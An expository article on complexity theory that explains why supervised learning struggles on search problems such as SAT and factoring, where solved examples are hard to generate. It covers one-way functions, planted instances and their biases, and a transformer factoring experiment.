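# Limits of supervised training for tasks whose solved examples cannot be efficiently generated

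## Search problems, verifiers and solved examples

Supervised training adjusts a machine-learning model until it reproduces the correct solutions to many example problems, in the hope that it will then solve new problems of the same kind. People can supply the solutions for tasks such as labelling photographs or translating sentences. For some mathematical and computational tasks, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows how to efficiently produce solved problems that resemble the ones that matter. Examples include satisfying logical formulas, proving theorems and finding faults in software. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time it takes to solve problems, has exact terms for this situation and a few theorems about it.

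### Finding, checking and deciding

The subset sum problem is to find numbers in a given list that add up to a target, such as 121 from the list 14, 23, 31, 38, 52 and 67. Finding a solution takes trial and error, but checking a proposed answer such as 23 + 31 + 67 takes only two additions. Six numbers have only 64 subsets, so one can try them all, but each further number doubles the count. Sixty numbers have more than $10^{18}$ subsets, while checking a proposed answer still takes fewer than sixty additions.

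A search problem is a relation $R(x, y)$ between instances $x$ and solutions $y$. Given $x$, the task is to find a $y$ for which the relation holds. In a sudoku, $x$ is the partly filled grid and $y$ the completed one. A verifier tests whether $y$ solves $x$. For the sudoku, it checks that no row, column or box repeats a digit and that the completed grid matches the printed clues. The verifier is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of $x$, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

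A decision problem asks whether a solution exists. If the target in the example changes from 121 to 122, the answer becomes "no" because none of the 64 subsets has that sum. For subset sum, a reliable source of yes/no answers is enough to find solutions too. Given a solvable instance, a solver can remove the 14 and ask whether the remaining numbers still reach the target. If they do, the 14 stays out; if they do not, it goes back in. After the solver has done this for each number in turn, the numbers that remain form a solution. This method does not help with search problems in the class TFNP, where every instance has a solution, because the answer to the yes/no question is always "yes".

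Search and decision problems have different training labels. In a search problem, the label is the solution $y$, which the verifier can check. In a decision problem, the label is a single bit, and the verifier can confirm a "yes" if given a solution but cannot confirm a "no".

### P, NP and coNP

P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" instance has a short certificate, such as a solution, that a verifier can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. The same goes for colouring a map with three colours so that no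 neighbours match, and for tens of thousands of other problems. One can translate any of these problems into any other, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. These problems are called NP-complete, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In the restricted form 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause consists of three alternatives, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

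The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which the "no" instances have short certificates. It is not obvious what such a certificate would look like for subset sum. One can prove that no subset sums to 122 by listing all 64 sums, but for sixty numbers the list would have more than $10^{18}$ lines. Some "no" instances do have short proofs. For example, if every number is even and the target is odd, no subset can sum to the target. But nobody has found a scheme that gives short certificates for every "no" instance of an NP-complete problem. Such a scheme would make NP equal to coNP, and most theorists assume that none exists.

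P is contained in both NP and coNP, because a run of a polynomial-time algorithm certifies its own answer, whether that answer is yes or no. So if P = NP, then NP = coNP. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Hard instances and how often they turn up

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an efficient algorithm that fails on even a few instances does not solve the problem. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true through an algorithm too slow to use.

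A trained model faces a distribution of instances, so hardness on average is the more relevant notion. A problem is hard on average for a given distribution if every efficient algorithm fails on at least a $1/p(n)$ share of the instances, for some polynomial $p$ in the instance length $n$. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) describes a stricter version, which Yuri Gurevich framed as a game in 1989. An efficient challenger draws an instance and gives it to a solver, who wins by finding a solution or if none exists. The game is hard if no efficient solver wins with probability even $1/p(n)$. The challenger need not know any solutions, and nobody may be able to tell who won a round, since a solver who returns nothing may have received an instance with no solution.

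Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, treat whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness as a central open problem. The best partial answer, which Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021, concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved on all inputs in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. This is only slightly better than exponential time, while researchers hope to reach polynomial time. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would therefore leave open whether the instances in a given training set, or in the target distribution, are hard.

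A function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute $f(r)$ from $r$, but no efficient attacker who sees $f(r)$ for a random $r$ can find an input that gives the same output, except with a probability that shrinks faster than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. Almost all of classical cryptography depends on such functions. Nobody knows whether they exist, and *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) notes that a proof that they do would imply P ≠ NP. This is because inverting $f$ is a search problem with an efficient verifier, which computes $f$ on the proposed input and compares the result with the given output. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could therefore invert every such $f$.

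### What supervised training needs

The target distribution is the one on which the model is meant to succeed. The training pairs $(x, y)$ come from a generator, whose instances may follow a different distribution. Suppose the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of instances differ by at most $\delta$. Then a model that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on fresh instances from the generator errs with probability at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ on the target. When $\delta$ is close to zero, the examples are representative, and a good test score indicates similar accuracy on the target. When $\delta$ is 0.3, a model that scores 99% on the generator's instances may fail on 31% of the target, and a test set from the same generator will not reveal the higher error rate.

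Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, say that a sampler, their term for a generator of labelled data, should be efficient and complete. An efficient sampler runs in polynomial time, which matters because training can consume millions of examples. A complete sampler gives every instance some chance of appearing. This is a much weaker requirement than being representative, since the chance may be tiny. They also describe how a biased sampler misleads. If all the "yes" instances are shorter than the "no" instances, the model learns to classify by length. A subtler bias occurs when every example belongs to an easy subproblem that nobody has recognized as such. The model then does well on the data but learns nothing about the rest of the problem.

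Generating instances without solutions is usually easy. For example, a program can generate a random 3-SAT formula by picking three variables at random for each clause and negating each with probability 1/2. This is nearly instant even for formulas with thousands of variables, but it produces only the instance $x$, without a solution $y$ or even a yes/no label for whether the formula is satisfiable.

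Drawing an instance *together with* its solution is a different ability. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam recall Russell Impagliazzo's observation that an efficient procedure for drawing pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is hard to solve for anyone who does not see $y$, exists exactly when one-way functions exist. Given a one-way function $f$, the procedure can draw a random $r$ and output $f(r)$ as the instance and $r$ as the solution. Conversely, given such a procedure, the function that maps its coin tosses to the instance must be one-way, because anyone who could invert it could recover coin tosses that lead to $x$, rerun the procedure with them, and read off a solution.

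Hard problems might therefore be abundant even if nobody could efficiently generate them together with their solutions. Impagliazzo called such a world Pessiland. According to *Quantum Pessiland* (2026), it has no one-way functions, even though some NP problems are hard on average there. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Pessiland.

Trainers can get solved examples in four ways. First, people can write solutions, but only to problems they have managed to solve. Second, in solver labelling, one draws instances and runs an existing algorithm on each. The instances can follow the target distribution exactly, but Yehuda and colleagues point out that for NP-hard tasks the running time of such solvers grows exponentially or worse, so the method can produce examples in bulk only for small or easy instances. Third, in planting, also called backward generation, one chooses a solution and then builds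 an instance around it. For subset sum, this means writing down sixty numbers, selecting some at random and using their total as the target. This takes very little computation, but it favours targets that many subsets reach. Fourth, one can alter a solved example in ways that preserve its label. Multiplying all the numbers and the target by seven doesn't change whether the answer is "yes" or "no", though the new examples remain very similar to the old ones. Training from a verifier, in which a model proposes solutions and learns from those that pass, requires only instances and a checker, so it needs none of these four methods.

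### Which assumptions stand in December 2026

P versus NP is open. In his post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he expects no solution in his lifetime "by man or machine". The other two assumptions, that NP ≠ coNP and that one-way functions exist, are also unproven, since a proof of either would prove P ≠ NP. Neither has been disproved. A practical algorithm showing P = NP would largely end the shortage of solved examples, because solver labelling would then be efficient for every search problem with an efficient verifier.

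In November 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of one major separation, VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials using only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to P ≠ NP because circuits limited to these operations may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and the proof offers no technique for handling ordinary computation. Unconditional lower bounds for general computation remain far beyond current techniques, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026).

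A stronger assumption than P ≠ NP has fallen. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. Hundreds of results about the hardness of other problems relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of any fixed width in time

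$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Since $\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually outgrows $\log\log n$ by any factor, the exponent drops below $cn$ for every $c > 0$. An internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm without human input, according to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Simpler human-written arguments followed within days, and Cook (2026) reported a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* at the end of November.

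We can therefore no longer say that SAT needs exponential time, but the arguments about solved examples never required this. They concern only what can be done in polynomial time, such as whether a polynomial-time generator can cover an NP-hard problem or a polynomial-time attacker can invert a function. The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) observe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that its exponent exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ once $n$ is large. They propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. It rules out only algorithms whose exponents fall below this bound, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it. Many of the lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

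The speed-up also does not extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that the best known method for subset sum still takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much for the new algorithm to help.

Labelling examples with a solver takes as much computation as it did before the new algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the original paper's parameters that even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory. Practical solvers use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning, which records a new clause at each dead end to avoid repeating it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version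 of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

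## Factoring: unlimited solved examples of an unsolved task

Someone who cannot solve a task may still be able to produce perfect solved examples of it. For the parity function this is a theorem. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. To make a solved example of length $n$, toss coins to get random bits $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and output

$$x_1 = r_1, \qquad x_i = r_{i-1} \oplus r_i \ \text{ for } i = 2, \dots, n, \qquad \text{label} = r_n,$$

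where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they agree. For $r = 1,0,0,1$ the string is $1,1,0,1$ and the label is 1, which is correct because the string has three ones. The label is always correct, since every $r_i$ except the last occurs in two of the $x$'s and cancels when one adds them up. The examples also follow the uniform distribution exactly. Because $r_i = x_1 \oplus \dots \oplus x_i$, each string comes from exactly one sequence of coin tosses, so all $2^n$ strings are equally likely.

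Each output bit of the generator depends on at most two random bits, whereas a constant-depth circuit needs exponentially many gates to compute the parity of a given string. Such a circuit has a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, however long its input is. Kane, Ostuni and Wu (2025) present this lower bound alongside the generator in *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits*, and trace the generator to 1987 papers by Babai and by Boppana and Lagarias. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can therefore produce unlimited correctly labelled parity examples, although they cannot label arbitrary strings they are given.

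Generating solved examples of a function is never harder than computing it, because anyone who can compute the function can draw a random input and compute its label. *Sampling Permutations with Cell Probes is Hard* (2025) makes this point and also describes Emanuele Viola's result that constant-depth circuits can approximately generate examples of every function that depends only on the number of ones in its input.

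An ordinary computer can find the parity by counting, so this example applies only to very weak machines. Factoring seems to show the same gap for every computer now in use.

### Multiplying two primes

RSA encryption relies on numbers $n = p \cdot q$, where $p$ and $q$ are large random primes of equal length. Anyone who can recover $p$ and $q$ from $n$ can break the encryption. To make a solved example, one draws random 1,024-bit numbers until two are prime, multiplies them to get $n$, and keeps the two primes as the solution. About one in 710 numbers of that length is prime, and primality tests run in polynomial time, so a laptop can produce such examples continuously.

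This is planting, since the solution comes before the instance. Planting usually distorts the distribution of instances, but here the generated instances have the same distribution as the target instances, because the owners of RSA keys make their keys in the same way.

Going from $n$ back to $p$ and $q$ is another matter. The best known algorithm for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes time

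$$\exp\left((1.923 + o(1)) (\ln n)^{1/3} (\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right),$$

which grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. The largest RSA number that anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits, according to O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Peter Shor's algorithm would do it in polynomial time on a large, reliable quantum computer. "Efficient" below refers to ordinary computers.

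### Random generatability

Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko (2025), in *Quantum Machine Learning Advantages Beyond Hardness of Evaluation*, call a function random generatable if an efficient algorithm can produce labelled examples of it. Pablo Arrighi and Louis Salvail introduced the property in 2006 under the name "random verifiability". It comes in two versions, both for a function $f$ with one-bit labels and a distribution $D$ of inputs:

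- $f$ is *exactly* random generatable if a polynomial-time algorithm turns random bits into pairs $(x, f(x))$, with $x$ distributed according to $D$ and the label correct with probability 1.
- $f$ is *approximately* random generatable if the algorithm also receives a number $\varepsilon > 0$, may take time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and produces pairs whose distribution differs from the correct one by at most $\varepsilon$ on any set of pairs. The errors may lie in the inputs, the labels or both.

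Parity meets the exact definition. If the label is the pair of primes instead of one bit, factoring meets the approximate definition, because a generator with a fixed time limit has a tiny chance of finding no primes.

For some functions, even solved examples are probably hard to generate on an ordinary computer. Molteni and colleagues consider functions that a quantum computer can evaluate efficiently and an ordinary one presumably cannot. They prove that these functions are not random generatable, meaning that no efficient ordinary algorithm can produce random inputs together with their labels, unless everything a quantum computer can efficiently decide falls within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most theorists doubt. Such a generator would place the functions low in the hierarchy, because one could label a given $x$ by searching for random bits that make the generator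 output $x$ and reading off the label. Solved examples of these functions would have to come from quantum computers or physical experiments.

### Solved instances that stay hard

For many problems, it is easy to write a generator of solved instances, but those instances may also be easy to solve. Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990) asked when the instances stay hard for someone who does not see the solutions, in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, which was presented in 1988. One motive was to let users prove their identity. A user could publish a logical formula, keep a satisfying assignment secret, and show that they know one without revealing it. This is safe only if nobody else can find a satisfying assignment.

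They defined a game in which the generator outputs an instance $x$ with a solution $w$, and an adversary who sees only $x$ tries to find a solution. The adversary wins by finding any valid solution, even if it differs from $w$. A generator is $\alpha$-invulnerable if, for every polynomial-time adversary, there are infinitely many instance lengths at which the adversary wins with probability at most $1 - \alpha$.

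The obvious generator for subset sum, which plants a random subset, fails this test when it draws its numbers from a large enough range, because an algorithm by Lagarias and Odlyzko then solves almost every instance. The obvious generator for satisfiable formulas is also weak because planting introduces bias.

Abadi and colleagues proved three theorems about invulnerable generators:

- If any problem in NP has one, then SAT has one. Their generator for SAT picks a program from a list of all candidate generators, runs it, and translates the result into a formula with a satisfying assignment. It inherits a fixed fraction of the hardness of any good generator on the list, and nobody needs to know which one that is.
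- Any level of invulnerability above zero can be raised to any level below 1. One generates instances, attacks them with an algorithm that often succeeds, and discards those it cracks. Each round raises $\alpha$ to at least $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, for example from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.8.
- Standard techniques cannot derive invulnerable generators from P ≠ NP alone. There is an oracle, a black box that all algorithms may consult, relative to which P ≠ NP holds but no invulnerable generator exists. A derivation would have to use methods that break down in the presence of such a box.

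### The equivalence with one-way functions

An efficient generator of solved instances that are hard on average exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Abadi and colleagues argued both directions. If $f$ is one-way, the generator can pick a random $r$ and output the instance $f(r)$ with the solution $r$. Conversely, given a generator, the function $g$ that maps its random bits to the instance alone is hard to invert, because anyone who found bits that produce a given instance could rerun the generator on them to get a solution.

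The second direction needs one more step. If every efficient solver fails on at least a $1/p(n)$ share of the instances, then efficient attackers fail to invert $g$ in at least that share of cases, but they may still succeed often, so $g$ is only weakly one-way. A standard construction by Andrew Yao turns $g$ into a strongly one-way function by applying it to $k$ independent inputs, so that an attacker must invert all of them. With $k = n \cdot p(n)$, an attacker who handles them separately succeeds with probability at most $(1 - 1/p(n))^{n p(n)}$, or about $e^{-n}$. Yao's proof shows that efficient attackers who handle them jointly also have only a negligible probability of success.

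For factoring, $g$ uses random bits to generate two primes and outputs their product. Factoring RSA numbers is hard on average if and only if $g$ is at least weakly one-way.

The theorem does not provide a way to add solutions to a given supply of hard instances. *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness* (Livne, 2009) shows that, under certain restrictions, no general method can do this. If one-way permutations exist, then for every polynomial $\lambda$ there is a search problem with an efficient source of hard instances that no efficient generator of solved pairs can cover using at most $\lambda(n)$ random bits. In Livne's construction, the solution to each instance includes random bits that would make such a generator produce the neighbouring instances, which differ in one bit, along with their solutions. One could then start from any solved instance and reach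 any other by changing one bit at a time, so the problem would be easy. The result does not apply to search problems with an efficient verifier, because checking a solution in this construction takes slightly more than polynomial time.

### Why the examples do not make factoring easy

Suppose that polynomial-time training on polynomially many generated pairs produced a model that factors most RSA numbers. Then generating the pairs, training the model and running it on a given $n$ would together be an efficient factoring algorithm, because each step is efficient. If factoring is hard on average, no such training can work, whatever the network or the training method. Molteni and colleagues describe the intuition that data a classical machine could have generated cannot make a hard problem easy.

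The argument also requires the trained model to run quickly. Otherwise, as Gyurik and Dunjko (2024) explain in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, a learner could finish immediately by storing the examples and leaving all the computation to the model.

*A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* gives a construction in which learning fails even though examples are easy to generate. Let $g$ be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that reorders the $n$-bit strings. The label of a string $t$ is the parity of the bits of $g^{-1}(t)$ selected by a hidden string $r$. Someone who knows $r$ can draw a random $s$, output $t = g(s)$ and compute the label directly from $s$. The resulting $t$ is uniformly random, so the examples are perfectly representative. But a model that could label a fresh $t$ could be used to invert $g$. The proof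 assumes that everyone has access to $g$ only as a black box. In that setting, it refutes a conjecture by Sweke and colleagues that examples of a function class are hard to generate whenever the class is hard to learn.

The argument does not apply to labels from a slow solver, a physical experiment or a human expert, because these contain the results of work that the learner could not have done. Gyurik and Dunjko bound how much such data can help. They show that if a function can be learned efficiently from examples, an efficient program can also compute it on most inputs, given one suitable string of polynomial length, called advice, for each input length.

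The argument also covers only the total computation for generating the data, training the model and using it once, so a developer might in principle train with an enormous amount of computation and afterwards factor numbers quickly. The trained weights would act as advice. Cryptographers usually assume that factoring remains hard even with advice of polynomial length. Under this stronger assumption, no amount of training yields a fast model of polynomial size that factors large numbers.

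The argument also doesn't apply to any single input size, because "polynomial time" describes how running time grows with input size. If both factors are below $2^{15}$, trial division by odd numbers finds one within $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ divisions, and a neural network could also learn to factor such numbers.

A model can also succeed partially. A problem can be hard on average even if efficient algorithms solve most of its instances, and a model may predict some bits of a factor correctly without finding the rest. But a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 recovers a prime factor in polynomial time from the leading half of its bits, so a model that reliably predicted that half would in effect have solved factoring.

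### An attempt to learn factoring

In November 2026, O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to factor numbers with transformers, the type of network behind language models. They wrote $n$ and its factors $p$ and $q$ in binary, hid blocks of the factors' bits and trained the network to restore them. To factor a new number, the network starts with both factors hidden, guesses all their bits, then repeatedly hides some and guesses again. The training program generated 16,384 examples at each training step. For each example, it drew two random numbers below $2^k$, moved each up to the next prime and multiplied the primes, rejecting any product in the test set.

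The table gives the share of test numbers that the networks factored completely in a single attempt.

| Maximum bits per factor | Parameters | Training steps | Solved with 1,024 revision steps | Solved with 16,384 revision steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 325 million | 100,000 | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 | 325 million | about 348,000 | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 | 12 billion | 109,000 | 0% | 0% |

The 15-bit result is less impressive than it looks. Only about 6.2 million products are possible at this size, and training went through them roughly 266 times. Although the test products were new to the network, it had already seen their prime factors in training. The best score took 16,384 revision steps, each a full run of the network, while the same number of simple divisions would have factored any of these products.

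Each additional bit per factor roughly doubled the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss (prediction error). O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the network learned a kind of brute-force search and found no shortcut like those in the better factoring algorithms. If the doubling continued, going from 15-bit factors to the 1,024-bit factors of a common RSA key would multiply the number of training steps by $2^{1009}$. Results from one method on small factors don't establish that every learner would need exponentially more training, but they are consistent with the argument above.

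A predictor can reach a loss of about 0.262 without factoring, by copying the visible bits and computing others from the visible parts of the factors. No network solved any test numbers until its loss fell below that value, so the earlier drop in loss did not show that a network was learning to factor. Below that value, networks solved more numbers as their loss fell.

For the 34-bit factors, the researchers also tried to complete the network's guesses with Coppersmith's method. This factored one of 15,523 test numbers with 68 bits:

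$$182990651592147505079 = 15850613929 \times 11544704351.$$

The paper's abstract presents this as an advance over an earlier record of 56 bits, but the paper's own statistics suggest the result was luck. A procedure with no learning, which picks a random $p$ in the possible range and divides $n$ by it, would be expected to come close enough 0.62 times in the same number of attempts. The network's partial successes were also only slightly better than chance. It got the first ten bits of a factor right for 189 of the numbers, compared with an expected 152 for the random procedure.

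The generator also did not quite match the RSA distribution. It did not require full-length factors, so only about a quarter of the 100,000 test products at this size had two 34-bit factors.

### What solved examples do guarantee

Even when a task is too hard to solve, some efficient predictions about it are better than others. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, give the example of a bet on whether the number on a licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Someone without time to test it can still see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and can estimate from the density of primes that the chance is a little over a fifth. (The number is in fact $271 \times 28099$.)

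They define an optimal polynomial-time estimator for a yes/no question $f(x) \in \{0, 1\}$ as an efficient program $P$ whose average squared error is as low as any efficient program can make it. For every efficient program $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x) - f(x))^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\right] + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ follows the target distribution and $\varepsilon$ is small in a sense that the theory specifies. Under some further conditions such estimators are calibrated, so that about 30% of the instances to which $P$ assigns 0.3 have the answer "yes".

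Kosoy and Appel prove that a problem has an optimal estimator whenever an efficient sampler can produce instances from approximately the target distribution, together with labels that are correct on average. They call such problems samplable (Kosoy earlier called them generatable). The proof gives an explicit procedure, a brute-force form of supervised learning. Given a time budget $k$, the procedure lists all programs of up to about $\log k$ bits, runs each for $k$ steps on about $(\log k)^2$ generated examples, selects the program with the lowest average squared error and applies it to $x$. Any fixed competitor $Q$ is on the list once $k$ is large enough. From then on, the selected program does about as well as $Q$ or better, provided the examples measure the errors accurately. No such procedure is available in general without a sampler. Kosoy and Appel also show that every problem has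 an optimal estimator if the estimator may use advice, but that some problems have none without it.

The procedure has no practical use, since a program of 1,000 bits enters the list only when the budget reaches about $2^{1000}$ steps. The bound on $\varepsilon$ is also weak because it holds only on average over time budgets, not for each one.

The best efficient prediction may also carry no information. Kosoy and Appel show that if one-way functions exist, there are samplable problems for which the constant answer 1/2 is optimal. A likely example is deciding whether the smaller prime factor of an RSA number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Multiplying random primes gives any number of correctly answered instances, but nobody knows an efficient way to do noticeably better than guessing. If no such way exists, a learner with unlimited perfect examples can do no better than to answer 1/2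 every time.

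## Satisfiability formulas built around a hidden solution

Planting works for RSA numbers partly because each has exactly one pair of prime factors. But a logical formula may have no solution, one, or too many to list, and planting overproduces formulas with many solutions. For random 3-SAT, one can calculate the size of this bias.

### Random 3-SAT

A random 3-SAT formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses with randomly chosen variables and negations. The ratio $m/n$ is its density. A clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Since there are $2^n$ assignments, the average number of solutions is

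$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

Nearly all large formulas are satisfiable at low densities, and nearly none are at high densities. The change happens at about 4.27 and becomes more abrupt as $n$ grows. Formulas near this threshold take solvers the longest. The value 4.27 comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics. A 2015 proof that such a threshold exists covers only sufficiently long clauses, according to *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026).

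The average number of solutions can be much larger than the typical number. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the average is about $10^{40}$, yet almost no such formula has a solution. The average is high because rare formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

### Why formulas with many solutions appear too often

To plant a solution, one picks a random assignment $A$, draws random clauses and keeps only those that $A$ satisfies. *Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* (2008) describes this with a table that has a row for every formula, a column for every assignment, and a 1 wherever the assignment satisfies the formula. All columns contain equally many 1s, so planting amounts to picking a random 1 from the table. A formula with twice as many satisfying assignments is therefore twice as likely to be picked.

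The same holds for any search problem. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of instance $x$ in the target distribution and $N(x)$ its number of solutions. If a generator draws pairs $(x, y)$ with probability proportional to $P(x)$, then it outputs $x$ with probability

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)\,N(x)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

*Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) gives this result for planted 3-SAT. Instances without solutions never appear. The chi-square distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, follows directly:

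$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{N(x)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}-1\right)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when all instances have equally many solutions, as with RSA numbers. The gap $\delta$ between a model's error rates on the generated and the target instances satisfies $\delta \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the target distribution consists of three equally likely instances with 1, 2 and 9 solutions. There are twelve instance-solution pairs, so the generator outputs the instances with probabilities 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. The mean number of solutions is 4 and the variance is 38/3, which gives $\chi^2 \approx 0.79$ and a bound of 0.44 on $\delta$. A model that can solve only the third instance scores 0.75 on the generated data and 0.33 on the target, a gap of 0.42.

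For larger problems nobody can list all the instances, but an identity in *Computational Complexity, Phase Transitions, and Message-Passing for Community Detection* (2014) helps. It states that $\mathbb{E}[N^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[N]$ times the average number of solutions of a *planted* formula. So $\chi^2 + 1$ is the factor by which planting raises the average number of solutions. For large random 3-SAT formulas this factor is approximately

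$$\chi^2 + 1 \approx \sum_{z=0}^{n} \binom{n}{z} 2^{-n} \left(\frac{48 + 8(z/n)^3}{49}\right)^{m},$$

where $z$ is the number of variables on which another assignment agrees with the hidden one. At the threshold density the sum grows roughly like $e^{0.07n}$. It exceeds a thousand for 100 variables and a million for 200. The largest terms are those with $z$ near $0.76n$, so most of the solutions in this average resemble the hidden one.

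A large $\chi^2$ does not prove that $\delta$ is large, since a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions can dominate the variance. But planted formulas also differ from random ones in a way that simple counting can detect.

### The trace of the hidden assignment

Planting excludes one of the eight ways to negate the variables in a clause, the one that makes all three literals (variables or their negations) false under the hidden assignment $A$. Three of the remaining seven patterns contain one true literal, three contain two, and one contains three. That makes $3 + 6 + 3 = 12$ true literals out of 21. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that a literal in a planted formula therefore agrees with $A$ with probability 4/7. With the eighth pattern included, the probability would be 12/24, or 1/2.

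A simple attack sets each variable to true if it appears more often unnegated than negated, and to false otherwise. At a density of 4, each variable appears about 12 times, and this majority vote matches the hidden assignment for about 69% of variables. At a density of 100, it matches for more than 99%. Even when some variables are wrong, the resulting assignment is a good starting point for local search.

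One can also recognize planted formulas without knowing $A$, by squaring the difference between each variable's numbers of plain and negated appearances and averaging the squares over all variables. At a density of 4, this average is about 12 in random formulas and 14.9 in planted ones. With 1,000 variables it varies by chance by only about 0.6, so the test almost always distinguishes the two kinds, and $\delta$ is close to 1. A model trained on planted formulas can learn to rely on the vote more than is justified for random ones.

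### Quiet and deceptive planting

*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* proposed balancing the signs by hiding two solutions, $A$ and its opposite. Each clause must then contain both a true and a false literal under $A$, which leaves six patterns that together contain equally many true and false literals. But the local search program WalkSAT, which repeatedly flips variables in unsatisfied clauses, still solves these formulas in polynomial time. Once a few variables agree with one of the two solutions, the variables that share clauses with them tend to agree with it too.

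Jia and colleagues instead hide a single assignment and choose a clause with $t$ true literals with probability proportional to $q^t$, for some $q$ below 1. This makes clauses with several true literals rarer. True and false literals balance when

$$(1-q)(1+q)^2 = 1,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.618$. About 57% of clauses then contain one true literal, 35% two and 7% three, compared with 43%, 43% and 14% in ordinary planting. For smaller $q$ the formula is "deceptive", meaning that the majority vote favours the opposite of the hidden assignment.

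In tests at a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with $n$ on balanced formulas and even faster on deceptive ones, but only polynomially on ordinary planted ones. Survey propagation, an algorithm that passes probability estimates between clauses and variables, solved ordinary planted formulas up to a density of 5.6 but failed at 4.25 on balanced formulas, as it did on random ones.

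However, solvers can struggle with a planted formula even if it does not resemble a random one. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) call a planting "quiet" if it leaves the properties of typical instances unchanged. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must get different colours, ordinary planting is quiet over a wide range of densities because no colour is favoured anywhere. They note that this does not carry over to satisfiability.

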